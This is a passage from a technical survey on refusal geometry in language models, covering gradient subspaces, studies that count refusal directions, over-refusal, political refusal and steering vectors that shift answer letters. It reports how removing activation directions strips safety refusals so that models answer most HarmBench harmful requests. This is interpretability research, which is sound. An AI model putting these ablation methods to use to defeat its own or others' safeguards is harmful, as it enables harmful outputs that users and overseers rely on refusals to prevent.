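Some software can run a model and alter its activations but cannot backpropagate. *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching* (Constantine, 2015) addresses the same problem for simulations. Perturbing each of the $m$ coordinates in turn takes $m + 1$ runs per gradient, or about 545,000 runs for 133 gradients. The paper's method instead measures the slope along $q$ random directions, which takes $q + 1$ runs per gradient, and then fits a low-rank matrix to all the measurements. On a simulation with 100 inputs, the error fell sharply only once $q$ exceeded 50.

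For a transformer, a rank-8 matrix with 4,096 rows and 133 columns has about 34,000 free parameters, so the method needs at least 254 measurements per gradient, or about 34,000 runs in total. The perturbation size also matters. Constantine and Gleich found that overly large steps produced a clear gap between eigenvalues where the true function had none.

### Gradients first, variance indices second

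The budget suggests a two-stage design. It is a proposal, and its parts come from the methods already described.

1. Compute gradients for about 400 varied prompts, run the bootstrap, and keep up to eight leading directions that also capture most of the squared gradient on held-out prompts.
2. Choose axes within this subspace. A Sobol index belongs to a particular axis, so rotating the axes changes the indices. One option is to rescale the subspace so that the prompts vary equally in every direction and use the eigenvectors of the covariance-weighted $C$ there. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated.
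3. Treat the remainder of the activation, outside the subspace, as a ninth input.
4. Estimate total indices for all nine inputs with 1,000 base samples, which takes 10,000 runs.

The total is about 11,200 forward passes, compared with 4.1 million for all the coordinates. The design also makes the covariance matrix much easier to estimate, because the matrix has only 36 distinct entries inside an eight-dimensional subspace, instead of 8.4 million for the full activation.

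The second stage corrects errors that gradients cannot reveal. If a direction has a large eigenvalue but a tiny index, either ordinary prompts hardly vary along it or the behavior has small but steep ripples along it, like those of $0.1\sin(50x_2)$. The index of the remainder shows whether the first stage missed something. For example, swapping in another prompt's remainder can move the activation from one cluster to another and reveal a change in behavior that the gradients within each cluster don't show.

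The first stage can also miss a direction along which the output has a small slope but the activations vary widely. Suppose the mean squared slope along a direction is 1% of that along the leading one, but the variance of the activations is 400 times as large. To first order, that direction contributes four times as much to the output variance as the leading one. If the remainder has a large index, the analyst can add the leading principal components of the activations to the subspace and repeat the second stage.

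Correlation between the subspace and the remainder is still a problem, so an index above 1 would again be a warning. Only the first stage needs a differentiable score, so an analyst could find the subspace with a logit margin and then estimate the indices from a judge's ratings of 10,000 generated replies.

### The cost claim for Recursive Feature Machines

Winninger proposes the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) mainly as a fast substitute for refusal cone optimization, and estimates that RFM takes about $5 \times 10^9$ operations and the cones roughly $10^{18}$. The RFM estimate is for computing one kernel matrix, the table of similarities between about 1,000 activations with about 5,000 entries each, and comes from $1{,}000^2 \times 5{,}000$. The cone estimate comes from multiplying 1,000 steps, 64 prompts per step, 1,000 tokens per prompt and 8 billion parameters, which gives $5 \times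 10^{17}$.

These figures do not cover the same work. The RFM figure leaves out the model runs that produce the 1,000 activations. If each prompt has about 50 tokens, the same method of counting gives $1{,}000 \times 50 \times 8 \times 10^9 = 4 \times 10^{14}$ operations for these runs, which is 80,000 times the quoted figure. The RFM figure also leaves out the eigendecomposition that Winninger lists next to it, which for 5,000 dimensions takes on the order of $10^{11}$ operations, about 25 times as many as the kernel matrix.

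With the runs included, RFM takes roughly a thousandth as many operations as the cones, instead of one two-hundred-millionth. Part of that advantage comes from assuming shorter prompts for RFM. With prompts of equal length, RFM needs 1,000 forward passes, while the cones need 64,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. That is about 190 times as much computation if a backward pass counts as two forward passes, which agrees with Winninger's report that RFM took seconds and the cones took hours on the same laptop.

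RFM saves much less compute relative to the active subspace recipe, which needs 400 to 2,000 forward-pass equivalents, about the same as RFM's 1,000 forward passes. RFM's practical advantage is that it needs less memory, because it avoids backpropagation, which has to store intermediate results for every layer it passes through. Winninger ran all the experiments on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, using models compressed to 4 bits per weight.

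RFM needs more tuning. Winninger found it sensitive to the bandwidth, the regularization and the number of rounds, and chose these settings and the layers by accuracy on held-out prompts. Testing each new setting requires repeating the matrix calculations but not the model runs, so even a search over many settings adds little compute.

Testing the subspace can take more computation than finding it. The models in this study reason at length before answering, sometimes for more than 4,000 tokens. Generating 100 such replies with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations, eight times as many as collecting the activations. The analyst has to generate a new set of replies for each number of directions ablated. For a reasoning model, the choice of search method may therefore have little effect on the total computation.

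### Stability across prompt sets

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with another sample from the same source, but a different source of prompts can change it more. Winninger trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B to separate harmful from harmless prompts. On a combination of two popular benchmarks, mostly in English and heavy on cybersecurity, the probes quickly exceeded 95% accuracy. They did much worse on a more varied set in four languages, with a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt. An analyst who used only the narrow set could conclude that one direction is enough and find that result stable under resampling.

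Reweighting the prompts is one way to test this without new runs. For factual recall, Guo and colleagues chose donors that were somewhat too likely to share a relation, such as "is a citizen of", with the recipient. They weighted each pair to correct for this and recalculated the swap indices. The uneven weights reduced the effective sample size from 500 pairs to between 350 and 376, depending on the limit on extreme weights. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small still ranked first, with an index of 0.197 instead of 0.181, and the top five groups were the same under all three limits. An analyst could reweight harmful prompts by topic in the same way, as long as every topic has some prompts.

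In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) vary both the number and the source of the prompts used to compute a gradient subspace. They want to stop models from refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. They compute one gradient for each of 200 harmful prompts, stack the gradients and keep the ten leading singular vectors, as in the active subspace method. They then fine-tune the model. When a training example is a harmless request that the model tends to refuse, they remove the part of the update that lies in this subspace.

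However, the gradients are derivatives of the training loss with respect to the model's trainable weights. The resulting subspace contains directions in weight space, so an analyst cannot add them to an activation or ablate them from one. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about activation subspaces.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, changing the number of prompts used to find the subspace hardly affected how often the fine-tuned model complied with harmless requests or how safely it answered harmful ones. The table shows compliance, in percent, for three sources of harmful prompts. The last row shows the results without the subspace step but with the rest of Chen and colleagues' method, which trains the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently.

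| Source of harmful prompts | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest | OKTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks combined (default) | 95.1 | 77.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 90.2 |
| Hex-Phi | 94.7 | 76.0 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 95.1 | 75.3 | 93.5 | 97.0 | 89.5 |
| No subspace step | 90.7 | 69.0 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 88.4 |

Changing the source moves compliance by at most 1.7 points. Leaving out the subspace step lowers it by 3.3 to 8.0 points on the first four benchmarks, enough that the test could have detected a subspace that did not work. On CoCoNot, the two effects are about the same size, so the stable result there is little evidence that the subspace worked.

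The three subspaces could differ even though compliance is similar. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by averaging the gradients of 200 new harmful prompts, and found that the subspace contained 82% to 89% of the average's squared length, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the dominant direction carries over to new prompts, but averaging cancels the parts of the gradients that differ between prompts. If 30% of each gradient's squared length lies along a shared direction and the rest points in unrelated directions, the shared direction contains about 99% of the squared length of the average over 200 prompts, but only 30% for a typical prompt. The agreement may also come partly from the target responses, since Chen and colleagues point out that refusals are often highly repetitive.

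The computation was modest. On one data-center graphics card, finding the subspace took 2.17 minutes, and ordinary fine-tuning took 9.53.

An analyst can use the stored activation gradients to test directly whether different kinds of prompts share the same directions, without running the model again. The analyst sorts the gradients by type of harm, language or question format, computes a subspace for each group, and measures how much of the squared gradient each subspace captures on the individual prompts of every other group. If the hacking subspace captures 85% on held-out hacking prompts and 80% on prompts about self-harm, the two groups largely share their directions. If the second figure is 10%, the subspace is mostly specific to hacking, even though 10% is far more than the 0.2% expected of eight random directions.

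## How many directions control refusal

Published counts of the directions that control refusal range from one to more than five. The studies often count different things and examine different kinds of refusal. They all intervene by removing or adding directions, and this section uses the removal results below only to measure dimension.

### One direction in 13 chat models

In each of 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single difference-in-means direction that controlled refusal. They tested each direction by removing it on 100 harmful requests and adding it on 100 harmless ones. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A reply can avoid those phrases and still be useless, so they also used a classifier to judge whether the replies to harmful requests were harmful. General damage to the models does not explain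 the result, because scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points for the largest model in each family. However, those models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

So one well-chosen direction can be enough, but others might also work, since the method picks only one. The result also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the direction removed and no system prompt, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Adding its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, reduced this to 4.4%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model could still follow an instruction to refuse even with the direction removed.

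### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more directions by gradient descent. They trained $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one so that every combination with non-negative weights,

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

would suppress refusal when removed and cause it when added, with little effect on other replies. These combinations form a cone. Negative weights are excluded because they would push against refusal.

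Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and removed each one separately. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these directions worked poorly, and performance fell faster in small models than in large ones. They suggest that a longer activation vector leaves more room for separate directions.

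Each direction in a five-dimensional refusal cone is supposed to work alone, so the cone's dimension does not imply that all five directions must be removed to stop refusal. The output may even depend on only one direction. Suppose a model refuses when the margin $m = a + b - 1.2$ is positive, with $a = b = 1$ on harmful requests and $a = b = 0$ on harmless ones. Setting either coordinate to zero on a harmful request lowers the margin from 0.8 to −0.2. Adding 1.5 to either one on a harmless request raises it from −1.2 to 0.3. Every direction between the two axes also changes the margin's sign in both cases, so these directions form a two-dimensional refusal cone. Yet the gradient is $(1, 1)$ everywhere, so the gradient outer-product matrix $C$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue.

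Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions could also weaken the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. When they searched with a penalty for violating this condition, they still found several directions that affected refusal, each weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect grew steadily as they removed more of these directions together, and it exceeded that of removing the difference-in-means direction once they removed four.

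This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, but it isn't conclusive. In the example, removing both $a$ and $b$ also lowers the margin further than removing one, although the score depends on only one combination. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they list as a limitation.

### Removing one, three and five directions

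In a single-author workshop paper from July 2026, Winninger removes several directions together and measures how much refusal is left. The study fits an RFM, the kernel classifier from "The case for active subspaces", to activations from pairs of harmful and harmless requests in four languages. The 720 pairs are split into 500 for training, 120 for testing and 100 for validation. The models are four Qwen3 reasoning models and Qwen2.5 7B, which does not reason before it answers.

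The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that each model answered with harmful content, according to automated judges. Each heading includes the number of directions removed. The topic method computes a difference-in-means vector for each topic and keeps the least similar ones.

| Model | None | Difference in means, 1 | RFM, 1 | RFM, 3 | RFM, 5 | Cone, 5 | Topics, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
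| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 | not run | 0.12 |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, one direction is clearly too few and three make a large difference. Removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models unchanged, so the effect is specific to the directions found. In the 1.7B model, removing random directions raised the share answered from 0.22 to 0.45, so general disturbance could explain part of its result.

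Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviors in more dimensions. The Qwen3 results fit that, but size can't be the whole explanation. When Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from older Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench was 79%, 84% and 78%, so it didn't fall steadily with size. Qwen3 models differ from these in their training and in reasoning before they answer. The number of directions that control refusal in the Qwen3 14B model is unknown, because it still makes most of its refusals after five are removed.

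By contrast, when the directions were added in Qwen3 8B, only the first reliably made the model refuse harmless requests. The second did so on some requests but soon turned the output into nonsense, the third and fourth had hardly any effect, and the fifth had none. Winninger does not know whether this asymmetry comes from the model or from a mistake in the implementation.

A linear score can produce the same asymmetry. Change the margin to $m = a + 0.5b - 0.4$, and suppose the model's text breaks down if we add more than 0.7 along any direction. Then we can induce refusal by adding $a$ but not by adding $b$. On a harmful request with $a = b = 1$, removing $a$ leaves a margin of 0.1, so the model still refuses until we remove $b$ as well. But removing the single direction $(1, 0.5)$ would also stop the refusal, because it sets $a + 0.5b$ to zero. The number of directions that one method has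 to remove is therefore only an upper limit on the number needed.

The study's exact numbers are uncertain for several reasons. The two judges agreed only 84% of the time. Performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell in the 14B model, and Winninger cannot explain why. The procedure removes each later direction only in proportion to its eigenvalue, so removing "five directions" does not completely remove all five. The comparison with other methods is also uneven. HarmBench was one of the sources for the 720 pairs, so RFM may have been fitted on some of the test requests. Winninger trained the cones on a different set of prompts, with the models' reasoning switched off.

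### Safety refusals and instructed refusals

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, turn the count into a definition. Let $S_{\text{add}}(k)$ be the share of replies that are coherent and show the behavior after steering with a $k$-dimensional subspace, and $S_{\text{abl}}(k)$ the share that are coherent and no longer show it after removal. The steering dimensionality is the number $t$ for which

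$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \ \text{ for } k \ge t,$$

and both must hold for addition and for removal. In this October 2026 study, they tried subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both Qwen and Llama. The subspaces were built from 200 differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests, using k-means clustering, singular value decomposition or PCA. All three methods gave reliable control in Qwen, but PCA did not in Llama. PCA's weaker result is not surprising, because it subtracts the average difference, which is the difference-in-means direction itself.

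Refusals unrelated to safety were much harder to control. Wang and colleagues contrasted a refusing and a complying reply to the same harmless question, and in one test they told the model to refuse every request. Even removing five directions hardly reduced refusal in Llama, and in Qwen it made the text incoherent. The subspace for safety refusals also had little effect on instructed refusals, which fits what Arditi and colleagues saw with Llama-2's system prompt.

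Some other subspace of one or two dimensions might still control instructed refusal, so these results don't show that it needs more than five. The activations for safety refusals came from the end of the request, before the model had replied. Those for instructed refusals came from the end of a finished reply, where an activation may reflect that the model has refused without having caused the refusal.

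### Eleven reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 such categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

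Adding nearly any of them nonetheless made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Only the wording of the refusal differed. For instance, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it is an AI. At the reported strengths, most refusal rates were above 90%, which leaves little room for differences, but Joad and colleagues describe a similar trade-off at lower strengths. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left refusal near its starting rate of 50%.

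For ten of the eleven directions in Gemma, removing that direction alone stopped at most 4% of refusals in a pool of harmful prompts. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all the categories stopped 81%.

One shared control direction would explain both results. Suppose only a direction $u$ affects refusal, and each category's direction is the sum of $u$ and an equally long vector specific to that category, with these vectors perpendicular to $u$ and to each other. Every category direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with $u$, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.5, as in Gemma. Adding any of them pushes the activation along $u$ and induces refusal. Removing one from an activation that lies along $u$ leaves half of the component along $u$, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Averaging the eleven directions mostly cancels the category-specific vectors, so removing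 the average leaves only about 8% of the component along $u$.

This account is an inference from the geometry, but Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders. A small core of features appeared in every refusal category, while many others appeared in only one or a few.

### Over-refusal and political refusal

Over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request that looks harmful, may have a different geometry from correct refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked models to perform ordinary tasks, such as translation, on alarming text. For each task, they computed one direction for correct refusals and one for over-refusals. They then measured how much of each set, taken across tasks, a single direction could capture.

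| Model | Correct refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal depends on the task and spans more dimensions. The table clearly supports this only for Llama, as they acknowledge in an appendix. In that model, removing the general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. Steering that took the task into account eliminated over-refusals, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 30%. Removing the general direction therefore cannot correct over-refusals without also reducing refusals of harmful requests. These figures come from single runs, and the main dataset contained only 48 over-refusals, all from two tasks.

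Political refusals give a sharper test, because if a single direction controlled all refusals, steering along it could not remove political refusals and leave safety refusals intact. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) steered Qwen3-Next-80B away from refusing questions about Chinese politics. The model's refusals of those questions fell from 92% to 24%, while it still refused 99% of harmful requests. In two 4-billion-parameter models, the same method also reduced safety refusals, from 99% to 55% in one and from 98% to 78% in the other. The two kinds of refusal seem to be separable in the larger model, but only along some directions, since seven other steering vectors for that model, built with different formulas or training prompts, lowered its safety refusals to between 81% and 92%.

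### How training shapes the count

Why should refusal depend on so few directions at all? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to the repetitive openings of the refusals in training data. When a model trains on a refusal whose first token is $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

$$g = -w_r + W p,$$

where $w_r$ is the output vector of that token, $p$ contains the model's current probabilities, and $W p$ is the average output vector under those probabilities. If every refusal starts with the same token, all the gradients share the term $-w_r$ and training tends to push the activations the same way.

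To measure this concentration, Labunets uses the stable rank, which for a matrix $G$ of stacked gradients equals

$$\mathrm{sr}(G) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_m}{\lambda_1},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $C$ for this loss. It is 1 if all the gradients lie along one line. For the table that records which token opens each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. "I" opened 99.5% of the Llama-3.1-8B refusals that Epifantsev and colleagues counted, which gives a stable rank of 1.005.

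Labunets computed these gradients in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for 80 harmful prompts, paired with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different openings. When all the refusals opened the same way, the stable rank in the middle layer used for steering was below 2, so the leading eigenvector of $C$ accounted for more than half of the mean squared gradient. More varied openings raised the stable rank. These results are close to a direct measurement of an active subspace for refusal, although the score is a training loss rather than a refusal margin.

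Labunets then trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, again varying the number of openings, and compared the versions when each refused about 60% of the questions. Versions trained on more varied openings had less concentrated activations, and removing one direction reduced their refusals less. Labunets did not try removing several directions, so it is unclear whether varied training raises the number of directions that must be removed or makes refusal hard to eliminate by removing any small subspace.

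The training method also matters. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Training on written reasoning about safety produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. The model's architecture independently affected how reliably steering worked. A count of refusal directions from one model may therefore not apply to another model, or to the same model after further training.

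### What the studies mean by dimension

The studies use "dimension" for at least four different numbers:

- **Variance explained:** how many principal components account for most of the variation in activations on refused prompts. Maskey and colleagues count the components needed for 80%.
- **Eigenvalues of $C$:** how many directions the output score is sensitive to.
- **Directions needed to suppress refusal:** the size of the smallest subspace whose removal stops it, which Winninger tries to find.
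- **Directions that can induce refusal:** how many perpendicular directions each cause it when added. Wollschläger and colleagues require this of the vectors that span a cone.

All four can differ for the same model. For example, we can add ten coordinates to the earlier model with margin $m = a + b - 1.2$. These coordinates encode the topic of the request, vary equally and have no effect on $m$. Explaining 80% of the variance among harmful requests then takes eight components, all of them about topic. $C$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, and removing one direction is enough to stop refusal. The number of directions that can induce refusal depends on the length of the vectors we add. With length 1.5, we can find at most three perpendicular directions that induce refusal. With length 3, we can find twelve, one for each dimension of the space, because each needs only a small component along $(1,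 1)$.

The variance count can also be the smallest. Suppose the model refuses when the larger of $a$ and $b$ exceeds 0.4, and that hacking requests have $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ while requests about self-harm have $(0, 1)$. These activations lie on one line, so a single component explains all their variance. But the score responds to $a$ on hacking requests and to $b$ on self-harm requests, so $C$ has two equal eigenvalues. Removing any single direction leaves at least one kind of request refused, so suppressing refusal on both kinds requires removing two directions. Either coordinate alone can induce refusal.

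Even two measures of spread can give different results. Labunets measures activations from the average harmless activation, so the spread includes the shift shared by all harmful prompts. PCA removes that shift first. If the shift has a squared length of 100 and the remaining variation is spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions with a variance of 1 each, the stable rank is 1.5, but PCA needs 40 components to explain 80% of the variance.

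García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the ten largest entries in their steering vector held only 1.9% of its total magnitude. This is compatible with the single-direction account, because a single direction can have nonzero entries in every coordinate. They present it as a complication for that account.

### A measurement that could settle the count

A common test would keep the model, the prompts and the intervention fixed and vary only the method that supplies the subspace. Swapping activations between prompts suits this better than removal, since it tests suppression and induction together. One possible design has four steps:

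1. Collect pairs of prompts with the same length and topic, one refused and one answered, for each kind of refusal: harmful requests, over-refusals, political questions and instructed refusals. Set some pairs aside for testing.
2. Let each method propose subspaces of increasing size. Report the eigenvalues of $C$ alongside them, with bootstrap intervals.
3. On the test pairs, swap only the subspace at every token position of one layer, then swap only the remainder. Have judges that researchers have checked against human ratings score the full replies for refusal and coherence.
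4. Take as the count the smallest size at which the subspace carries nearly the whole effect and the remainder almost none.

The lowest count any method achieves is only an upper limit on the number of directions that control refusal, but the counts would be comparable across methods.

Running the test on each kind of refusal separately and then on all of them together would show how much their directions overlap. If each kind needs one direction and the combined set also needs only one, the same direction controls them all. If the combined set needs four, each kind has its own direction, and a study limited to harmful requests would find only one of them.

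## Whether the most sensitive directions are good for steering

The direction with the steepest slope for a refusal margin can steer poorly, because the slope measures how a single score responds to a small step, and steering is meant to produce a large change in what the model writes. The closest test of whether sensitive directions steer well is from August 2026, when Gao and colleagues used gradients of the output score to decompose a standard steering vector. Their main tests concern social norms, not refusal.

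### A frozen vector and reassigned letters

Gao and colleagues used NormBank, a collection of everyday situations labeled taboo, normal or expected. They paired situations that share a setting and a behavior but differ in a detail. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The models answered A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected.

A difference-in-means vector, computed from up to 2,048 pairs, pushes from taboo toward expected. Two more vectors, computed the same way, push from taboo to normal and from normal to expected. The activations came from the last position of the prompt, after the answer options. Adding the first vector makes C more likely relative to A. The vector may shift the model's assessment of the behavior toward acceptable, or it may just favor the letter C.

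To separate these explanations, they froze the vector along with its layer, position and strength, and changed only what the letters stood for. Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector that acts on the judgment should raise A relative to B, while one that acts on the letters should still raise C relative to A. If $\Delta s(o)$ is the change that steering causes in the log-likelihood of letter $o$, then

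$$\text{meaning effect} = \Delta s(A) - \Delta s(B), \qquad \text{letter effect} = \Delta s(C) - \Delta s(A).$$

The table gives both effects for each assignment of letters. They are averages over the three vectors and four models, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
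| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The letter effect is larger under every new assignment. An effect of 3 multiplies the odds of one letter against another by about 20.

The letter column averages 3.6 and the meaning column averages 1.0, so the vectors carry some of the intended judgment, but most of their effect is on the letters. The averages separate the two effects because each label takes each letter equally often over the six assignments. A vector that acted only on letters would therefore have an average meaning effect of zero, and one that acted only on meaning would have an average letter effect of zero. The two averages add up to almost exactly the original effect of 4.63, as they would if the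 two influences were additive.

In this test, A was always on the first line, so the "letter" effect could be an effect of the line. A larger test independently varied the assignment, the order of the lines and the set of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3), giving 108 formats. The letter effect in the larger test treats C, Z and 3 as equivalent because each comes third in its set.

| Model | Meaning effect | Letter effect | Line effect |
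|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Qwen was the exception, with a larger effect on meaning than on letters. The letter effect was much weaker with unfamiliar symbols in all four models. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. The vectors therefore act mostly on the particular letters used to build them.

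Without steering, the models chose the right label only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, so they might have lost track of the new letters. But the letter effect still exceeded the meaning effect by 0.43 when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that each model solved under all six assignments, 309 in total.

### What the gradient subspace contains

To find which part of the vector produced the letter effect, they used the subspace of letter-margin gradients described in "The case for active subspaces". They built it from at most 64 training prompts per contrast. Under their 90% rule, the subspace had 4 dimensions for Llama, 8 for Mistral and Gemma, and 16 for Qwen. The gradients at any one prompt span at most two dimensions, so the directions that change the letters must vary from prompt to prompt.

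The next table compares the letter effects of several steering vectors. Here the letter effect is the change in the difference between two answer probabilities, averaged over the five new assignments. Squared lengths are relative to the standard vector's.

| Steering vector | Squared length | Letter effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (difference in means) | 1 | 0.215 |
| Its projection onto the gradient subspace | 0.154 | 0.207 |
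| The remainder | 0.846 | 0.002 |
| The projection, lengthened | 1 | 0.390 |
| Average gradient | 1 | 0.417 |
| Leading singular vector of the gradients | 1 | 0.398 |
| Difference between the letters' output vectors | 1 | 0.152 |
| Random vector inside the subspace | 0.154 | 0.009 |

The projection keeps 96.3% of the standard vector's letter effect with 15.4% of its squared length. The remainder has the other 84.6% of the squared length and keeps 1.0% of the effect.

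Part of this result follows from the construction, since a subspace that contains nearly all of the gradient must also contain nearly all of the first-order effect. But the separation also held at full steering strength, on new prompts, and with symbols not used to compute the gradients. The projection kept 95.0% of the effect with X/Y/Z and 83.3% with digits. The remainder does not isolate the judgment, however, since its meaning effect was 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector.

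Steering with the average gradient had almost twice the letter effect of the standard vector. This is because adding $\alpha v$ to every activation changes the average score by approximately $\alpha\,v^{\top}\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. Among vectors of a given length, this change is largest when $v$ points along $\bar g$. The leading eigenvector of the gradient outer-product matrix $C$ maximizes the average *squared* change instead. The eigenvector and the average gradient performed almost equally well here, probably because the gradients for one pair of letters mostly point in similar directions across prompts.

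The average gradient's letter effect exceeded its meaning effect by 0.526. This difference is larger than the letter effect itself, so the meaning effect must have been negative, with average-gradient steering moving the models slightly away from the intended label.

### Exceptions by dataset, layer and type of answer

Gao and colleagues repeated the letter test on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The average letter effect was again larger than the meaning effect under all five new assignments. Gemma, Llama and Mistral each showed this pattern, but Qwen showed the opposite. A second steering method, which adjusts selected attention heads, also had larger letter effects on NormBank in the three models where it worked. But on Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions labeled bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was larger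 under all five assignments.

The choice of layer may explain part of that last exception. For Social Chemistry, the vectors were added about halfway through the layers in three of the four models, instead of three quarters of the way through. On NormBank, the meaning effect also exceeded the letter effect at half depth, by 0.061, but at three-quarters depth the letter effect was larger by 0.236. A vector computed from activations earlier in the prompt, before the model had read the options, had a letter effect of only 0.004, but it was not useful because its meaning effect was also small, at 0.007.

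To see whether such results carry over to written replies, they tested published steering vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) in two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models scored 918 replies from 0 to 10.

| Behavior and model | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in judged score of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
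| Hallucination, 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Refusal, 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal, 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |

In the written replies, only hallucination in the 13B model and sycophancy in the 7B model changed by clearly more than chance. The refusal vector made the model much more likely to prefer refusing answers on multiple-choice questions, but it did not make the written replies refuse more. A preference for the letter A or B can't explain this difference, because swapping the letters left the multiple-choice effects of the hallucination and refusal vectors at 94% to 110% of their original size.

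### Choosing a score that tracks the judgment

On NormBank, at most 16 of the thousands of dimensions, selected by gradient, carried nearly all of the effect on the score. But the score measured a preference between letters, and for most of the models, raising it did not reliably change the judgment. A refusal margin between "Sorry" and "Sure" can mislead in the same way, because raising it may not reliably change whether the model refuses.

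One remedy is to average steering vectors computed under different letter assignments. Gao and colleagues did this for all six assignments and rescaled the result to the original length. Over the 108 formats, the letter effect of the standard vector exceeded its meaning effect by 0.58 on average. With this balanced vector, the meaning effect was larger by 0.96, and only Mistral still had a slightly larger letter effect. The effect under the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the effect on answers given as the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" rose from 2.85 to 3.91. However, the balanced vector moved both members of a pair in the same direction and slightly reduced how often the model ranked them correctly.

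For gradient methods, the order of the averaging matters. Let $g_\pi$ be the gradient of the margin for the intended label under letter assignment $\pi$, and suppose $g_\pi = m + l_\pi$. Here $m$ is common to all assignments, and the letter parts $l_\pi$ sum to zero over the six. The average gradient is then $m$, as desired. But the average outer product is

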